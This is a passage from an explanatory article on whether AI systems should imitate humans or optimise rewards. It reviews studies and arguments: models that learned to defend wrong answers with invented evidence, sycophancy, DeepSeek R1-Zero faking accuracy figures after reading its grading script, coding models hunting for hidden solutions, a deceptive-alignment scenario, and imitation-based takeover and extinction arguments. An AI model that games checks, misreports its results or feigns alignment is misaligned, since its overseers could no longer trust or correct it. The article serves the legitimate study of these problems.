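|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the models' work after training, but its correctness barely improved. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, people approved 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, and were wrong more than half the time overall. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

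The time limits made the judges easier to mislead, and both models were far weaker than current ones. But the judges had relevant experience and earned more for correct decisions, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results. The problem also grew during reward training, so the models did not simply inherit it from demonstrations. Wen and colleagues did not intend to produce misleading models.

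### Correcting a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with two answers, this penalty is 0.36, which cancels the judges' preference and leaves the model agreeing half the time, as it did before reward training. The penalty therefore doesn't remove sycophancy that the model learned by imitation. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and identify false beliefs. They did not test the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

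Another approach is to learn how far to trust the human advice. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) does this with two levels of training. The lower level learns a policy from the task reward plus a weighted shaping reward. The upper level adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more of the task reward alone. In simulated control tasks, the algorithms made full use of helpful shaping rewards and ignored harmful ones or even made them useful. For example, a negative weight could make consistently wrong advice useful.

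This method depends on the task reward being correct. Suppose a passenger praises the car for stopping at the sign, but the designer forgot to include a penalty for driving through. Driving through then earns more task reward than stopping, so the upper level can increase task reward by reducing the weight on the passenger's praise until the car drives through. The method would discard good advice about a missing norm in the same way that it discards biased feedback.

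*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) allows for errors in both the human corrections and the proxy reward. A person watches short recordings of the learner and can suggest a better action at some point in each. Training alternates between learning these corrections and maximising the reward while keeping to the corrections. In Atari games and simulated motorway driving, the method matched human preferences better than the alternatives, and the reward helped it overcome poor corrections.

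Combining the reward with a person's judgment helps most when the two fail in different situations. If the reward is misleading in 10% of situations and the person in 20%, and their errors are unrelated, both are misleading in only 2%. If the person also misjudges every situation that the reward gets wrong, both are misleading in 10%. For example, if a designer and a passenger both accept rolling stops, neither will correct the other.

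Developers can also replace human judges with a language model that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as empathy and social harmony because they might lead such a judge to reward sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, criteria that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than criteria that played them down. The effect was modest, and randomly chosen values increased such agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, the result suggests that well-meant instructions can introduce a bias even when no human compares answers.

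Where a program can check the result, a verifiable reward avoids the judges' taste. A mathematics checker gives no credit for flattery or a confident tone. But somebody has to choose the checks. Wen and colleagues automatically rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. They designed this reward to resemble their human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The full benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem, so a program could earn the reward and still fail most of them. More thorough tests would catch more of these failures, but many tasks have no such tests.

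### From the demonstrator to the judge

Human judges can remove a demonstrator's mistake if they notice it and object to it, but not a habit they consider normal. They can also introduce faults that no demonstrator had. For example, a model may learn to invent evidence because doing so wins the judges' approval.

Moving the bias to the judges can still make it easier to correct, because developers have more people to choose from when judges do not have to be able to do the task themselves. For answers to factual questions, a judge may need more time or expertise, and Shapira and colleagues suggest having different people ask the questions and rate the answers. They predict more sycophancy when the same person does both, since that person may share the mistake in the question, but they have not yet tested this.

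## When is staying close to human behaviour the safer choice?

A driver in a hurry won't usually mount the pavement to get round a queue, even if nobody has told them not to. People bring many such limits to a task, and the designer of a reward function leaves most of them out. A model trained to imitate ordinary drivers picks up these limits along with the drivers' bad habits, while one trained only on reward has only the limits in its reward function. It may therefore be worth copying some human faults to get these limits as well.

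### When the reward is the only limit

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by maximising its score. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game gives no direct reward for progress towards the finish. The program found a place where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets, and scored highly without finishing the race. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, it was reward hacking. A person would have known that the aim of a race is to finish it.

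Reward training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether it is a solution or a loophole, so a more thorough search makes reward hacking more likely. Suppose one strategy in 1,000 exploits a loophole and scores higher than any legitimate strategy. A learner that tries 10 strategies at random has a 1% chance of finding such a loophole, while one that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on tasks they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, the model had to build a prediction program in five steps and report its accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never opened the prediction program. It then submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file, which passed the automatic checks. Its written reasoning described this as a way to produce a valid submission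 in limited time.

R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining but then learned largely from examples. Their success rates were much closer, at 81.2% and 77.8%. Thaman calls the comparison strong evidence that reward-dominated training goes with more hacking, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls it only suggestive. The survey's description seems right, because the models' later training differed in several ways.

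Reward training also doesn't always lead to frequent hacking. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, whose training combined rewards with other methods, took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. On harder versions, they took shortcuts in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs, while R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, after removing the solutions from the test environment. Nearly every model looked for the solution anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this habit to training environments where the solution could be found, though tests on finished models cannot confirm that. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that when only the final answer to a science question is rewarded, guessing and checking is better than giving up,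 and a lucky guess earns as much reward as a derivation.

Human examples don't guarantee honesty, since people cheat too. Better checks can greatly reduce hacking. When Thaman closed the known loopholes, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of success. But people can only close loopholes they have thought of. Keeping a learner close to human behaviour might also protect against the others.

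### The argument that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this idea to the most extreme harm, human extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction.
3. A learner that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person.
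4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well.

They conclude that such a learner is very unlikely to cause extinction. The argument assumes only that the demonstrators would not cause extinction themselves, not that they are wise or fair. It therefore offers no protection against ordinary faults, since a car that imitates its drivers accurately may roll through stop signs as they do. It also does not rule out disasters short of extinction, because some people would use great power to oppress others.

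A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post about the same idea, adds that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them may not be either. There are no records of how people behave with abilities beyond those any human has had.

Other objections concern the fourth premise. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by Krueger, argues that a network needs something like human planning to imitate human decisions well. It warns that the network might learn to plan optimally instead, and that the optimal way to reach many goals includes taking control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner clever enough to take over the world could tell a human plan from an optimal one, and that training would favour the human version because it predicts the data better.

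Cohen and Hutter consider a different possibility, which they adapt to imitation from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Part of the network might develop its own goal, imitate people accurately during training to avoid being changed, and pursue that goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter argue that this part would contribute nothing to the predictions except approving the output of the part that did the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, and neither they nor Hubinger and colleagues test their claims on a trained network.

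Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code also led it to say that AI should enslave humanity, which gives some reason to doubt the fourth premise. Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which an imitator continues a story about an AI that conquers the world. They point out that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so an imitation of that author would not produce a working plan. If they are right, there is a limit to how much harm the imitator could do, but it might still behave badly.

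### When a machine cannot copy a person exactly

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano accepts that a perfect copycat would have the great advantage of never doing anything its user wouldn't do. But a machine's abilities differ from a person's, so it usually cannot copy the person perfectly, and its closest copy may be a bad one.

In Christiano's example, a robot learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail exactly as the person does. If it is judged by how often its behaviour matches the person's, it does best by failing every time. That matches 5% of the time, while stacking the blocks slowly never matches because the person never takes ten seconds.

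The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the robot's behaviour to the person's gives the same result. A robot that always fails has a divergence of log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0, while any chance of slow success makes the divergence infinite, because the demonstrator never showed a slow success. But the user wants the robot to succeed, even slowly. Christiano therefore thinks it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as an inferred reward or a person's rating of how well each action serves the intended behaviour. That brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

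Cloned drivers also fail in ways their demonstrators do not. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes one that had never learned to brake and steer round a slowing vehicle, because such moments were rare in its training data. In the same situation, a version trained through self-play, in which copies of a policy practise with one another, slowed down and passed safely. In collisions, the clone's average speed was 5.27 metres per second and the self-play version's was 1.95.

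Imitating humans can also limit a system's ability, even when the imitation is accurate. DeepMind's Go network trained on human games predicted expert moves better than its self-taught network but played much worse. If a medical system could recommend only what a typical doctor would, it could not recommend a better treatment that doctors had overlooked.

### Why a penalty may not hold a strong optimiser

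Developers often try to get the benefits of both methods by training with rewards while penalising the learner for moving away from an imitation-trained model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may not preserve human restraint, because it measures distance from a model of human behaviour rather than from human behaviour itself.

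Suppose no driver would drive on the pavement to pass a queue, but a clone in an unfamiliar traffic jam gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. This mistake adds only about 0.001 to the clone's training error in that state, so cloning hardly penalises it. A learner that then always drives on the pavement incurs a penalty of log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for departing from the clone. The penalty would be infinite if it measured the learner's distance from the real drivers instead. A learner can therefore stay fairly close to a clone that is itself close to the drivers, and still do something no driver would do.

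Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. When something happens for the first time, past behaviour cannot distinguish between these two explanations:

- The person will carry on as before.
- The person behaved normally until this event but will now maximise the reward.

If the program for the second explanation is 20 bits longer, that explanation still has about a millionth of the weight of the first. The learner can therefore start maximising reward while incurring a one-time penalty of about log(2²⁰) ≈ 14, however long it then runs. More human data helps very slowly, because fairly simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

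Real networks are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, while the learner played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. They limited the learner's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 in each conversation.

The learner found that when it said nothing, the student often said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. It used most of its permitted divergence from Mixtral to start this pattern. Once the conversation contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching to the learner's in 85% of comparisons at the lower limit and 89% at the higher one.

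The learner was no less silent in longer conversations. The higher limit allowed an average divergence of only about 0.08 per token in a 256-token conversation, but a learner can use up the total early and change everything that follows. The experiment used a simple reward and an old model, and it produced an unhelpful teacher, not a catastrophe. Still, it shows that a learner can exploit an imitator's uncertainty while diverging little from the imitator.

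Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious one, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give braking probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and coasting probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the imitator brakes with probability 0.8 and coasts with probability 0.05. With the remaining probability of 0.15, it asks the demonstrator for help.

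The cautious imitator never takes an action to which any of its plausible models assigns zero probability. With high probability, penalising a system for departing from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as penalising it for departing from the real demonstrator. The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, but a person must be available to answer, and nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could also limit how far a system can surpass people.

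### Machines that people can predict

A more immediate reason for a machine to act like people is that those working around it have to guess what it will do next. Self-play can produce excellent strategies that nobody else can follow. This is a problem in cooperative tasks, where a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan for both. It hardly matters in a competitive game such as Go, since an opponent's mistake helps the machine.

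*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two players share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each onion soup they serve. The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves or with other agents, and trained another by reward with a model cloned from human play as its partner. The human data came from about 16 recorded games for each kitchen.

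Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the cloned human scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. It sometimes also did better than two people playing together. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only one of the two pots, so an agent might wait for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other. In another, they acted as if everyone would move round the kitchen in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

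The successful agent used a clone of human players to learn what its partner might do, but was free to act differently itself. The recorded people played far from optimally, which made the clone a more useful training partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) extends this point to personal preferences. In its example, a person wants to cook tomato soup, but an agent trained with a varied group of efficient players adds onions and makes the soup worthless.

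Drivers depend on one another's conventions even more than cooks do. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) trained simulated cars through self-play and penalised them for departing from the behaviour of a model trained to imitate human drivers from just 30 minutes of recordings. The reward was 1 point for reaching a destination, with no term for traffic rules or keeping a safe distance.

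On new scenes, cars trained through ordinary self-play collided 8.9% of the time when all the other cars were copies of themselves, and 27.3% among replays of human drivers. With the penalty, these rates were 6.4% and 14.7%. The clone on its own had a similar collision rate among human drivers, 14.4%, but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the cars trained with the penalty.

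On the training scenes, the penalty also cut the cars' average distance from the human path from 1.32 to 0.54, and they succeeded almost as often. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that the cars learned to ignore many bad actions in the recordings. The trained cars went off the road 2–4% of the time, compared with more than 12% when the recorded actions were replayed. But the researchers had estimated those actions from the vehicles' positions, so the estimates, rather than the drivers, may have caused some of the errors.

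*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger model of human driving as the guide. The guided cars scored 0.741 on a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, where higher is better. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710 and the guide itself 0.766.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, went back to small amounts of human data but gave the cars about 60 years of simulated practice. These are the results among replays of human drivers, with the same kind of realism score:

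| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Leaving the road | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a pull towards people | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with further tuning in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The most realistic cars were not the safest, and keeping the self-play cars closer to human driving made them leave the road more often. But it also made their collisions less frequent and less severe. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars also kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. They took an average of 64 time steps to finish a trip, compared with 38 for self-play alone, which rewards arriving as early as possible.

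In this experiment, human data partly replaced the extra reward terms that other designers add. DriveZero learned without human paths but needed a reward with six scores for safety, rules and comfort. Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded only reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road, so their cars had to learn other driving conventions from human data or from practice with one another. The cars could learn to roll through stop signs in the same way, but the researchers did not test for this. The replayed drivers could not react to the cars, so the results may not carry over to real roads.

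### Choosing how far to move

A developer who combines imitation with reward has to choose how far the learner may move from its demonstrators. Suppose a clone of drivers at a busy stop sign rolls through 59.9% of the time, stops 40% of the time and escapes along the pavement 0.1% of the time. The designer gives 1 point for stopping and none for rolling through. But the reward also counts time saved, and because the designer forgot about pedestrians, using the pavement earns 1.5 points. By the earlier formula for training near a reference policy, a smaller β lets the learner move further from the clone:

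| Penalty weight β | Stops | Rolls through | Uses the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no reward training | 40% | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 35% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0% | 98% |

A strong penalty preserves much of the drivers' bad habit, but weakening it lets the learner exploit the designer's oversight. With β = 0.2, the car nearly always stops, but it uses the pavement about 30 times as often as the clone does. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to endanger pedestrians than to roll through a stop sign. The designer cannot use the reward to choose the right penalty strength, because the reward is wrong about the pavement.

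Staying close to the demonstrators risks keeping their shared habits and limits, as well as the clone's own mistakes in situations it has rarely seen. Moving further away risks reward hacking and behaviour that people cannot anticipate. Moving away is easier to justify for a mathematical proof that a program can check line by line than for a car at a junction, where the reward covers only part of what matters and a mistake can kill someone. Even at the junction, the designer can penalise a known human fault, such as rolling through a stop sign, while otherwise keeping the car close to human driving.
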